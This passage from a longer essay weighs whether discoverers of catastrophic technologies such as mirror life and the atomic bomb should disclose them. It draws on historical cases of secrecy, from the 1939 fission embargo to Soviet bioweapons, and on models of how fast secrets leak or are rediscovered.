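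The public hardly reacted. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard Glass's private briefing, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry. At a synthetic biology event in Paris in October 2025, most of the audience at a talk on mirror life barely knew the term or had never heard it. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also finds that awareness remains limited outside specialist circles. This need not count as a failure, because the warning mainly needed to reach scientists and research funders. Reaching them brought most of the benefit of publication and attracted less attention than an awareness campaign would have.

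### The scientists who disagree

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror life would be dangerous. A mirror bacterium could not use most of the food that natural organisms eat and would face fierce competition from them, so he expects it to struggle to survive. He told Ornes that it was about "position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that he was also unconvinced by such an early alarm. He fears that restrictions imposed 25 years before any danger will prevent valuable discoveries, and compares them to halting work on the transistor because of what social media might later do to young people.

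Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, objects mainly to broad restrictions. He thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science and wants people to distinguish them from mirror molecules, which could make useful medicines. His laboratory is working on a component that might make such molecules cheaper to produce, but Adamala and others regard that component as a natural place to stop. Other critics note that some sugars on cell surfaces already exist in both forms and that the immune system can recognise both.

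Alexander Titus, a member of an American commission on biotechnology, thinks the alarm distracts from biological threats that can already be measured, and worries that it is becoming a case of "the boy who cried wolf".

Scientists can safely investigate part of this dispute. Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*, reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has designed experiments to test, for example, whether immune systems would detect a mirror bacterium, without making one or bringing anyone closer to doing so. The centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence on immune defences is less certain. It is much harder to settle whether mirror bacteria would spread through the environment, because nobody can confirm that without creating them.

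These critics have expertise that a private group might easily have missed or undervalued, and publication let them respond. The funding is another reason to want outside scrutiny. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's early work, supported the technical report and helps fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that now coordinates the response. That fund asked the American National Academies to hold a workshop on the science and its risks, and the National Academies (2026) have since published the proceedings.

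### What had changed by late 2026

Two of the authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. By then, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

Institutions followed more slowly. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other American funders said they would not pay for work towards a mirror organism, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to a list of topics that could be misused. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror organisms "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum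 to agree on clear limits.

The firmest action came in July 2026, when the U.S. government barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. A footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds this work to "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which the policy defunds because it makes a germ or other biological agent more dangerous. The ban does not cover privately funded work. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, published after a conference in Singapore on 28 and 29 September, notes that there is still no binding global prohibition.

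These institutions all acted after publication, and private briefings alone seem unlikely to have produced public rules and statements. A foundation can quietly turn down a grant application, but it can't set a general rule against such grants without stating what is forbidden. Nobody is known to have tried to build mirror life since the warning, but that is much weaker evidence that publishing was safe, since hardly anyone could have made much progress in under two years.

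### When the people warned build the weapon

Selective disclosure had a very different result in 1939 and 1940. Szilard, who had already tried to stop physicists from publishing on fission, drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, which Einstein signed. In it, he wrote that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia. He asked the government to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of ore and help speed up their experiments. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee, which provided $6,000 for research.

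In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government. They had calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium of the right kind than physicists had assumed. They asked for strict secrecy because even a rumour might lead a German scientist towards the same idea. Their colleague Mark Oliphant passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who advised the government on the use of science in air defence.

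Frisch and Peierls expected an atomic bomb to kill large numbers of civilians and thought this might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. But they knew of no effective shelter from it, so they concluded that the best answer to a German bomb would be to threaten Germany with a similar one, and that Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack first.

Joseph Rotblat's conversations had already led to some research in Liverpool, but the memorandum led the government to set up a serious investigation under the MAUD Committee. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible. Its conclusions persuaded American officials to treat the project as urgent, which Einstein's letter had largely failed to do.

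The three physicists chose their recipients sensibly by the usual test, since both governments could act on the warnings and neither was likely to help Germany. But the warnings also encouraged both governments to build the weapon, and the scientists could not control what the governments did next. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the country had first refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

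The warnings from Einstein, Frisch and Peierls helped determine who built the atomic bomb first and how soon, but somebody would probably have built one later even without them. Scientists had published the discovery of fission early in 1939, and physicists in several countries soon saw that a bomb might be possible.

| | Uranium, 1939–40 | Mirror life, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Could owning it protect a country from a rival's? | Yes, through the threat of retaliation | No |
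| Did the people giving the warning suspect a rival of building it? | Yes, Germany | No rival project known |
| How soon could anyone build it? | Six years later, after a vast wartime effort | Probably at least ten years |
| Whom did they warn? | Their own side | Several governments and the UN, then everyone |

The first row seems to matter most. Frisch and Peierls gave any government that believed them a good reason to want a bomb, because having one might stop Germany from using its own. The warnings about mirror bacteria give a government no such reason to create them, because its own mirror bacteria would not protect its people from somebody else's, and could escape and kill them.

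This protection against an arms race lasts only as long as governments believe the warning. In the RAND report *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some people might build mirror life because they reject the scientific concerns, think they can control the risks or imagine that it would make a usable weapon. A country that secretly developed a treatment for its own population might appear to be preparing an attack. Adamala and colleagues therefore want any research on countermeasures to be open and international.

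A private warning can also make rivals suspicious. If one government is warned about a dangerous technology and a rival finds out, the rival may assume that the first is building it. Kalra and colleagues call secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing", and recommend that the United States work with China and commit to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are. A government can believably promise this about a weapon that threatens its owner, but Britain could hardly have done so about the atomic bomb in 1940.

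Lead time mattered because agreements take years. German chemists discovered fission less than nine months before Germany invaded Poland, which left physicists in hostile countries no time to reach an agreement. But even ten years of warning might not have prevented a race for a weapon that each side thought it needed. A workable design for AGI would be closer to uranium in this way, since its owner could expect great advantages over rivals as long as the AGI stayed under control. Telling one government about such a design would therefore resemble Einstein's letter more than the dinner with Relman.

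### Who is best placed

A good recipient can judge whether the warning is correct, can act on it, and would gain nothing by exploiting the knowledge. Few recipients have all three qualities. The specialists best able to judge whether a technology would work are often also the most able to build it, and the governments with the most power to prevent it may have the strongest reasons to want it.

One way around this, suggested by the mirror life case, is to approach people in stages. Esvelt went first to someone who could judge the argument but had no project of his own to defend or advance. The builders heard it after other experts had tried to refute it, and governments last, when the group could also explain why the organism would be useless as a weapon. If Esvelt had started with a defence ministry, officials might have begun by asking whether a rival was already working on mirror life.

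Research funders and academic publishers sometimes have more influence than governments. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that they are the "real levers" of scientific careers. If they refuse to support a line of work, legitimate research on it largely stops. They also have no military use for the result, which makes them safer to tell than a government. But they have much less influence over a technology that companies can develop with their own money, or that a state would pursue in secret.

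### Checking a claim that nobody can publish

Roosevelt could not check the physics in Einstein's letter, so he had to rely first on Einstein's fame and then on a committee. Fame is a poor test of whether a scientist is right. Expert review worked better in Britain, where the MAUD Committee found that a bomb would need many times more uranium than Frisch and Peierls had estimated, but that their main conclusion was correct.

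A recipient can reduce the danger of such a review by splitting the claim into parts. If a catastrophe would require four things to be true, four specialists can each examine one of them without learning the rest. If each specialist gives her part a 90 per cent chance of being true and the parts are independent, the whole claim has about a 66 per cent chance of being right. If one of them shows that her part is impossible, the claim is false and nobody else needs to hear about it.

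The weakness of this approach is that some dangers become clear only when someone combines knowledge from different fields. The chemists who made mirror molecules and the biologists who built synthetic cells knew little about each other's progress. According to Relman, they saw the threat once they began to combine their knowledge with that of immunologists. So at least a few trusted people have to see the whole argument.

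The American policy of July 2026 offers a model for choosing whom to tell. Institutions proposing federally funded research that could become dangerous must set up a panel of at least five qualified people with no conflict of interest, who may have to sign non-disclosure agreements. A separate independent board then reviews any such proposal that an agency is considering for funding, normally within 90 days, and reports to the public each year without revealing sensitive details. But the procedure begins only when someone proposes an experiment and asks for federal money, so it doesn't cover a discoverer who has only an idea and no wish to test it.

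In June 2025, the UN Scientific Advisory Board proposed that governments and companies develop trusted, confidential ways to verify claims about the most advanced AI systems, partly to reduce the danger of an arms race. Such methods would help a government check a rival's promise of restraint. They would be less useful to someone who claims to have a design for AGI, because the most direct test of that claim is to build the system.

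A recipient who still can't tell whether a claim is true can choose a response that is easy to reverse. If someone had brought Esvelt's worry to the NSF in 2019, the agency could have held back its $4 million for a year while immunologists investigated. A false alarm would have meant a one-year delay to a project that was expected to take decades.

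## How well past secrecy about dangerous technology held

Silence and selective disclosure both depend on people keeping a secret, sometimes for decades. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of attempts to do so, the first of which lasted only a few weeks. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) is the main history of the American attempts.

### The failed agreement of 1939

Szilard had wanted a pact among physicists since 1935, when he suggested that they share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists correctly thought that the chain reactions he then had in mind could not work, and they found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

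The discovery of nuclear fission at the end of 1938 made the danger real. A chain reaction would be possible if each uranium nucleus that split released enough neutrons to split others. Early in 1939 only two groups were trying to measure this, one at Columbia University in New York and the other in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. When Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, Columbia's leading nuclear physicist, to keep the work secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard wrote to Joliot anyway on 2 February. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission but not secrecy, so the French group had good reason to expect Fermi to publish first.

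By mid-March both groups had detected neutrons. On 15 March German troops entered what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi gave in to Szilard and Edward Teller and asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. The French had just published their result, but nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and Szilard's circle tried to keep that number secret. They proposed in a telegram to Paris that physicists continue to submit papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a team in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

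Joliot refused. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, two refugees had proposed. If others published first, his team might also lose the funding it needed to develop nuclear power. An inaccurate American press release had convinced the French that the main facts were already public. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

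Perhaps a few dozen physicists knew of the plan, which delayed Columbia's papers by about three weeks and doesn't seem to have slowed anyone's weapons research. This was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one group's decision to publish overrode everyone else's restraint. But Joliot also expected others to break the agreement, and a principle of conformity would have given him no reason to trust them.

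### The embargo of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper about reactors, and over the next few months he persuaded others to do the same, including Louis Turner of Princeton, who had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Then on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had carried out the first step of that route without seeing its connection with weapons.

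People outside a secret cannot know which of their results would reveal it, so the censors had to review the whole field. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send his committee any paper on fission before printing it. The committee released harmless papers and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, without government involvement. This self-censorship soon gave way to the formal secrecy of the Manhattan Project, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book in Physics Today.

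The embargo largely held until August 1945, when the government published Smyth's report. Papers on the discovery of plutonium submitted to *Physical Review* stayed unpublished until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*. But the embargo could not stop people elsewhere from having the same ideas. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reached a conclusion close to Turner's in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote his paper.

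Historians disagree about how much the embargo misled Germany about graphite, a form of carbon that can slow neutrons in a reactor. In the spring of 1940, Fermi's group found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to be suitable. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. Fermi objected angrily, but withheld it after a senior colleague asked him to. In January 1941, the German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite and decided that it would not work. The German project then relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

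In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) re-examine the wartime reports and blame a shortage of materials. Bothe's graphite was less pure than any that Fermi's group considered. By February 1942 the German army knew about the impurities but judged purer graphite practically impossible to make. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, before they found an unusually clean raw material in Pennsylvania. Park and colleagues also suspect that the figure Szilard wanted to hide was accurate only because of errors in the experiment.

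Their case that graphite was impractical for Germany in 1942 is persuasive. It is weaker for 1940, when a published American measurement of carbon might have led German scientists to suspect impurities sooner. But a physicist at Göttingen found the impurities in April 1941, so the secrecy probably delayed Germany by less than a year. The secrecy may also have held back America's allies, since Weart notes that British scientists too came to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

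### What Georgy Flyorov noticed

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for recent work on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, America or Germany had published anything on it for two years. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

Suppose Flyorov had initially put the chance of a secret American project at 10 per cent, and that two years of silence about fission were 90 per cent likely if the project existed and 2 per cent likely if it did not. The silence would have raised his estimate to 83 per cent. It was such strong evidence because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, so the missing papers left a noticeable gap. Someone who keeps a new discovery secret leaves no such gap if the idea has never appeared in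 print.

A narrow embargo by Breit's committee would have let through accidental disclosures like the Berkeley letter, but a broad one produced a silence that any regular reader could notice. The censorship itself was public knowledge in America, where TIME reported that scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice.

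Szilard had once drawn a similar inference. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris. It described Joliot's experiments as secret, and Szilard guessed that Joliot was working on fission. He was right, although the telegram may have been about something else. His and Einstein's letter to Roosevelt likewise treated Germany's halt to uranium sales as a warning sign.

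Flyorov's letter may have made little difference. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. The openness of earlier years had also prompted Soviet scientists to call for a bomb. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, urged a military programme on the basis of papers mostly published abroad. Soviet intelligence also had a better source than the journals, a copy of the British MAUD Committee's report. It almost certainly came from the civil servant John Cairncross, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's book *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books.

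### Spies and the Soviet bomb

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and its managers told most of them nothing about its purpose. Germany and Japan learned little about it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence, however, had a clear general picture of the project by the beginning of 1945, according to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. That June, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, a month before the Americans tested one.

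Even so, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 29 August 1949. Stalin had authorised new research in September 1942, but the programme stayed small, and its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, had to plead for more support. Physics Today's *History of the Soviet atomic industry* says that Stalin made it a top industrial priority only after Hiroshima. He made that change in response to the bomb's public use, after years of secret reports had failed to prompt it.

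Much of the remaining delay came from a shortage of uranium. The Soviet Union had very little until it obtained supplies from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and found deposits in Central Asia. Its scientists also had to check Fuchs's information because they could not be sure it was reliable. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved them a year or two. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed the Soviet bomb until about 1951.

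Governments could have used the four years of American monopoly to agree on international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed a plan in 1946, but Stalin suspected it was meant to make the monopoly permanent, and the talks failed. There was no defence against the bomb to build in the meantime.

The secret of the hydrogen bomb held up better against the same spies. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that Fuchs passed on early American ideas that did not work, and that Soviet scientists pursued one of them until early 1954. Fuchs also passed on an idea that later proved central to the successful design, but neither side understood its importance at the time. American physicists found the design in the spring of 1951. Soviet physicists found it about three years later, apparently on their own.

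American secrecy slowed the race less than these three years suggest. News of American decisions and tests made the Soviet effort more urgent. Bostrom suggests that a country may be unable to keep its secrets once it is more than about one generation of weapons ahead. If so, developing new weapons faster would mainly speed up both sides.

### Designing a bomb from public sources

After World War II, former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. The manuscript quickly became a test of what people could say in public.

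In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing secrecy more directly with the Nth Country Experiment. It asked physicists with new doctorates, who had no weapons experience or access to classified information, to design an atomic bomb from published sources. Three took part, never more than two at a time. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it and specialists told them what the result would be. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible.

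Unlike the scientists of 1940, the physicists knew that a bomb was possible, had two decades of published research to draw on, and could learn the results of experiments without doing them. They also didn't have to obtain nuclear material or build anything. The experiment therefore showed that secrecy no longer protected the basic design, but it did not show that two people could make a bomb.

A later episode suggests that a hint that a simple method exists can be enough to start people designing a weapon. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a nuclear bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. McPhee published the remark in a book. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that it prompted at least two people to develop plausible designs. Nielsen adds that the scarcity of nuclear material is still what stops people from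 building such bombs.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked it out from public sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret even if a private citizen works it out independently, and in March the government obtained a court order blocking publication.

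The secret began to come out while the case was in court. A researcher found a relevant weapons report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library; officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained similar information. The government then dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

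The court order had kept the article out of print for about six months, which probably achieved very little. Five countries already had hydrogen bombs, and any other country would first have needed atomic bombs to build one. The lawsuit may have done more harm than the article. Without it, readers would have had no easy way of knowing whether Morland was right, but they could tell from the government's reaction that he was at least close. Physics Today's review of Wellerstein's book raises the question of whether the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

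When an attempt to suppress information draws more attention to it, people now call this the Streisand effect. In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer who had put an aerial picture of her house online as part of a survey of the California coast. Only six people had downloaded the picture before the lawsuit, two of them her lawyers, but more than 400,000 visited the site in the month after it.

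*Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021), another review of Wellerstein's book, opens with the maxim that anyone who wants to keep a secret must also hide that there is one. The American Department of Energy has adopted a version of this rule, telling people with access to nuclear secrets not to comment on classified information that appears in public. The rule works only if they also stay silent about false reports, because otherwise their silence would confirm the true ones.

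Official silence works less well for a danger that few people have written about. Thousands of rumours about nuclear weapons circulate at any time, so refusing to comment on one reveals very little. If only one person has published a particular method of causing extinction, even a discreet request to withdraw it singles it out. If someone does make such a request, a private approach to the author is probably better than a lawsuit or a public appeal.

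### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union kept a far larger secret for much longer. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. By the time the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that became central to a greatly expanded weapons programme. Estimates put the programme's workforce in the tens of thousands, though most employees knew only about their own part of it.

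Western governments had suspicions but little proof. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the secret police confiscated hospital records. Some American scientists found the official explanation plausible. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

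In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American leaders first raised the matter with Moscow in private. Ken Alibek, formerly second in command at Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote a book about his work.

The state had hidden the programme's scale from the other parties to the treaty for about 16 years. It controlled where people worked and travelled, its secret police watched them, and the treaty provided for no routine inspections. A biological weapons programme was also easier to conceal than a nuclear one, because a laboratory that develops biological weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines.

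In this case, the people keeping the secret were the ones developing the weapons. The delay gave them time to expand the programme. Meanwhile, other governments could not effectively object to violations they could not prove, and doctors in Sverdlovsk had to treat patients without knowing what had made them ill. Secrecy about a danger reduces the risk only if the people keeping the secret are trying to prevent the harm, and outsiders often cannot check whether they are.

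### What made secrets last

| Secret | Who knew | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron measurements, 1939 | Perhaps a few dozen physicists | Weeks | The French group published |
| American fission papers, from 1940 | A small committee and selected researchers | About five years, though Flyorov noticed the silence within two | Official publication |
| Design of the atomic bomb | A minority of the Manhattan Project's staff | Until 1945 from the Soviet Union | Spying |
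| Design of the hydrogen bomb, 1951 | American weapons scientists and officials | About three years from the Soviet Union | Rediscovery |
| Soviet biological programme, 1970s | Tens of thousands, most of them only in part | About 16 years | Defectors |

Discipline seems to explain these differences better than the number of people who knew. The smallest group lost its secret within weeks, while the largest kept one for 16 years. In the spring of 1939 Szilard could not punish or reward anyone, and he was asking scientists to risk losing credit for a discovery. A year later, with German troops defeating France, American physicists accepted complete censorship of the same subject. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier. The Soviet government could enforce secrecy by imprisoning people who talked.

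A private discoverer has no such powers, and few people will feel a wartime sense of duty about a danger they have just heard of. But Breit's promise to preserve the original dates suggests that a peacetime group could protect the careers of people who keep quiet. Szilard even proposed paying younger physicists for the sacrifice.

Nuclear weapons spread slowly in large part because the materials were scarce, though people may credit secrecy. By the late 1960s a few young physicists could design an atomic bomb, yet only five countries had tested one. Uranium, reactors and processing plants were expensive, and governments could watch who bought and built them. The Soviet Union had a design for the bomb in 1945 but still needed four years of industrial effort to build it.

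Guards can control who enters a large facility, but the work done there leaves traces, such as the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government did not announce its first nuclear test, but the United States had just completed a system for detecting tests at long range, and President Truman announced the test three weeks later. Holloway thinks it might otherwise have stayed secret.

### When the secret is only an idea

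A dangerous method that needs no rare material or large facility would leave fewer traces while it stayed secret, but once the method became known, nothing else would hold back an attacker. Protection against its use would depend on how few people knew the method and how hard it was for others to think of it.

Among the nuclear cases, Szilard's idea of a chain reaction comes closest to successful secrecy. He had the idea in 1933, patented it and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart writes that for more than five years Szilard alone concentrated on the problem. He had told several colleagues, but few took the idea seriously, because nobody knew of an element in which the reaction would work. His lead ended within weeks of the news of fission. The secret lasted only while an essential piece of knowledge was missing, and Szilard could not control when somebody would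 find it.

Public-key cryptography became public even though nobody seems to have leaked it. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, invented it between 1970 and 1974. It lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, but American researchers published the same basic ideas in 1976 and 1977, so the invention stayed unknown to the public for only about six years.

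The discoverers in these cases stayed ahead for between two months, for Turner's paper, and about six years. Many physicists were studying Turner's question at the time, while hardly anyone else was thinking about Szilard's. Guards and oaths of secrecy cannot lengthen such a lead, because it ends when someone else makes the discovery independently. A few years' lead on a cheap method of killing everyone would help only if someone used the time to build a defence, because once others found the method, governments would have no material like uranium to control.

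### Secrets missing from the record

All these secrets came out, which is why historians know about them. If 100 people had each kept a dangerous idea to themselves and 20 of the ideas had later become public, the historical record would contain 20 failures and no successes. The most successful secrets would be ideas that scientists never told anyone about, and nobody can say how many of those there have been.

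Some secrets come out only because a government falls or decides to release them. A historian of the Soviet nuclear programme told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that until the late 1980s he had few sources except official statements, vague military writings and American government information. Around 10,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, at its wartime peak, yet the general public did not learn its main secret until 1974, when the government let a former officer publish a book about it. Both cases suggest that secrecy has held better than one would conclude from its well-known failures.

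The record can also make secrecy look more successful than it was, because spies try to hide what they have learned. Fuchs did not confess until January 1950, more than four years after he handed over the bomb's design. Holloway reports that, according to Russian documents, Fuchs had given away more than he confessed. Theodore Hall, another physicist who spied at Los Alamos, avoided public exposure until the 1990s. A terrorist group that obtained a dangerous method would be just as careful to hide it, so the lack of a known leak is weak evidence that a secret is safe.

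The two biases probably affect different kinds of secret. A lone discoverer who tells nobody is the least likely to appear in the record, so the record may understate how well such people keep quiet, though it does not overstate the chance of rediscovery. A large organisation that foreign intelligence services are watching is the most likely to have lost secrets without noticing, so its apparent successes deserve more suspicion.

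## Estimating how long a secret can last

A secret about a dangerous technology can end when someone who knows it leaks it, or when someone else makes the same discovery. The Soviet Union got its first atomic bomb design mainly from spies, but seems to have worked out the hydrogen bomb for itself. A discoverer can make a leak less likely by telling fewer people, but has much less influence over who else is working on the same problem.

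Suppose that leaks happen at an average rate of 0.4 per cent a year and rediscoveries at 10 per cent a year, independently of each other. The combined rate is 10.4 per cent a year. If the rates stay constant, the secret has a 65 per cent chance of ending within ten years. Preventing all leaks would lower this only to 63 per cent. It would raise the secret's median lifetime from about 6.7 years to 6.9, a gain of about three months.

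Adding the rates overstates the danger if the second finder might also keep quiet. If half of all rediscoverers kept quiet, rediscovery would end the secret at a rate of 5 per cent a year instead of 10. But each silent finder adds another group that could leak the secret.

### How fast secrets leak

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know whether hoaxes as large as conspiracy theorists allege could stay hidden. In his model, N people know a secret and each has a probability p per year of exposing it, deliberately or by accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 1−(1−p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average yearly rate of exposure, so the chance that the secret is out by year t is

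1 − exp(−t[1 − (1−p)^N])

where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. If 1,000 people know the secret and p is 0.000004, or four in a million, the yearly rate is about 0.4 per cent. The chance of exposure is then about 4 per cent in ten years and 33 per cent in a century.

The formula caps the rate at one exposure a year, so even if a billion people knew the secret, the chance of exposure in the first year would be only 63 per cent. The cap hardly matters for groups of a thousand or fewer.

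A more serious mistake affected groups whose size changes. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40, who die off over time, the original paper found that the chance of exposure reached 38 per cent after 29 years and then fell. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. The published *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) adds up the rate over the whole period instead of multiplying the latest rate by the number of years:

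1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ [1 − (1−p)^N(s)] ds)

Here N(s) is the number of people who know the secret at time s. With this version, the chance of exposure never falls. If N is constant, this version reduces to the first formula, so the figures for 1,000 people still hold. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version.

### Where the leak rate comes from

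The value of p is much less reliable than the formula. Grimes estimated it from three American scandals: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which officials left men with syphilis untreated, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic science. He assumed that each had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did, and calculated p from that.

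| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. With the FBI figure, a secret known to 1,000 people has an 89 per cent chance of coming out within ten years, compared with 4 per cent at the lowest rate. Grimes calculates that at the lowest rate, up to 1,257 people could share a secret for ten years with no more than a 5 per cent chance of exposure. At the highest rate, only about 20 people could do so.

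Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, thinks that three cases this different cannot support a general rate. Doctors had described the Tuskegee study openly in medical journals, for example, while Edward Snowden had to plan carefully and take great personal risks to expose PRISM. Hagen also points out that Grimes could use only secrets that had come out, which makes p too high. If there had been ten programmes like PRISM and only one had come out within six years, the same method would give a p about seven times lower.

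The headcounts push p the other way, making it too low. Grimes counted every employee of the National Security Agency, although most of them probably knew nothing about PRISM. He did this deliberately, because a larger N gives a lower p, which favours the conspiracy theories he was arguing against. The same choice is unsafe for a discoverer, who would underestimate the risk of a leak if she applied his rate to people who all know the secret. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p was about 100 times higher than his estimate.

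Grimes and Hagen were also interested in whether the public would come to accept that a conspiracy existed. Hagen notes that confessions often convince nobody, so a leak may leave a conspiracy intact. A dangerous secret can fail more easily, because a leaked method of mass killing could be enough if just one capable reader takes it seriously. The model also leaves out theft by outsiders, such as hackers, which would need a separate rate.

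Even at the FBI rate, a secret known to five people has only about a 1.2 per cent chance of being exposed within ten years. But that rate is an average taken from large institutions, and it cannot account for one person who rejects secrecy. Szilard's pact of 1939 failed within weeks because Joliot never accepted that secrecy was right. If all five people are committed to silence, rediscovery is probably a greater threat than a leak.

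### How often people find the same thing

In 1922 the American researchers William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They thought an invention becomes almost inevitable once the ideas it depends on are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such cases. In about a fifth of them the discoveries all came within a year of one another, but in about a third they were spread over a decade or more.

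These lists show that rediscovery is common, but we cannot calculate a rate from them because they leave out everything that only one person found. Publication also prevents some rediscoveries, because scientists usually drop a problem when they learn that somebody else has solved it. Merton argued that many apparently unique discoveries were about to be made by others. Keeping a discovery secret does not stop others from searching, so secret discoveries should be rediscovered more often than published ones.

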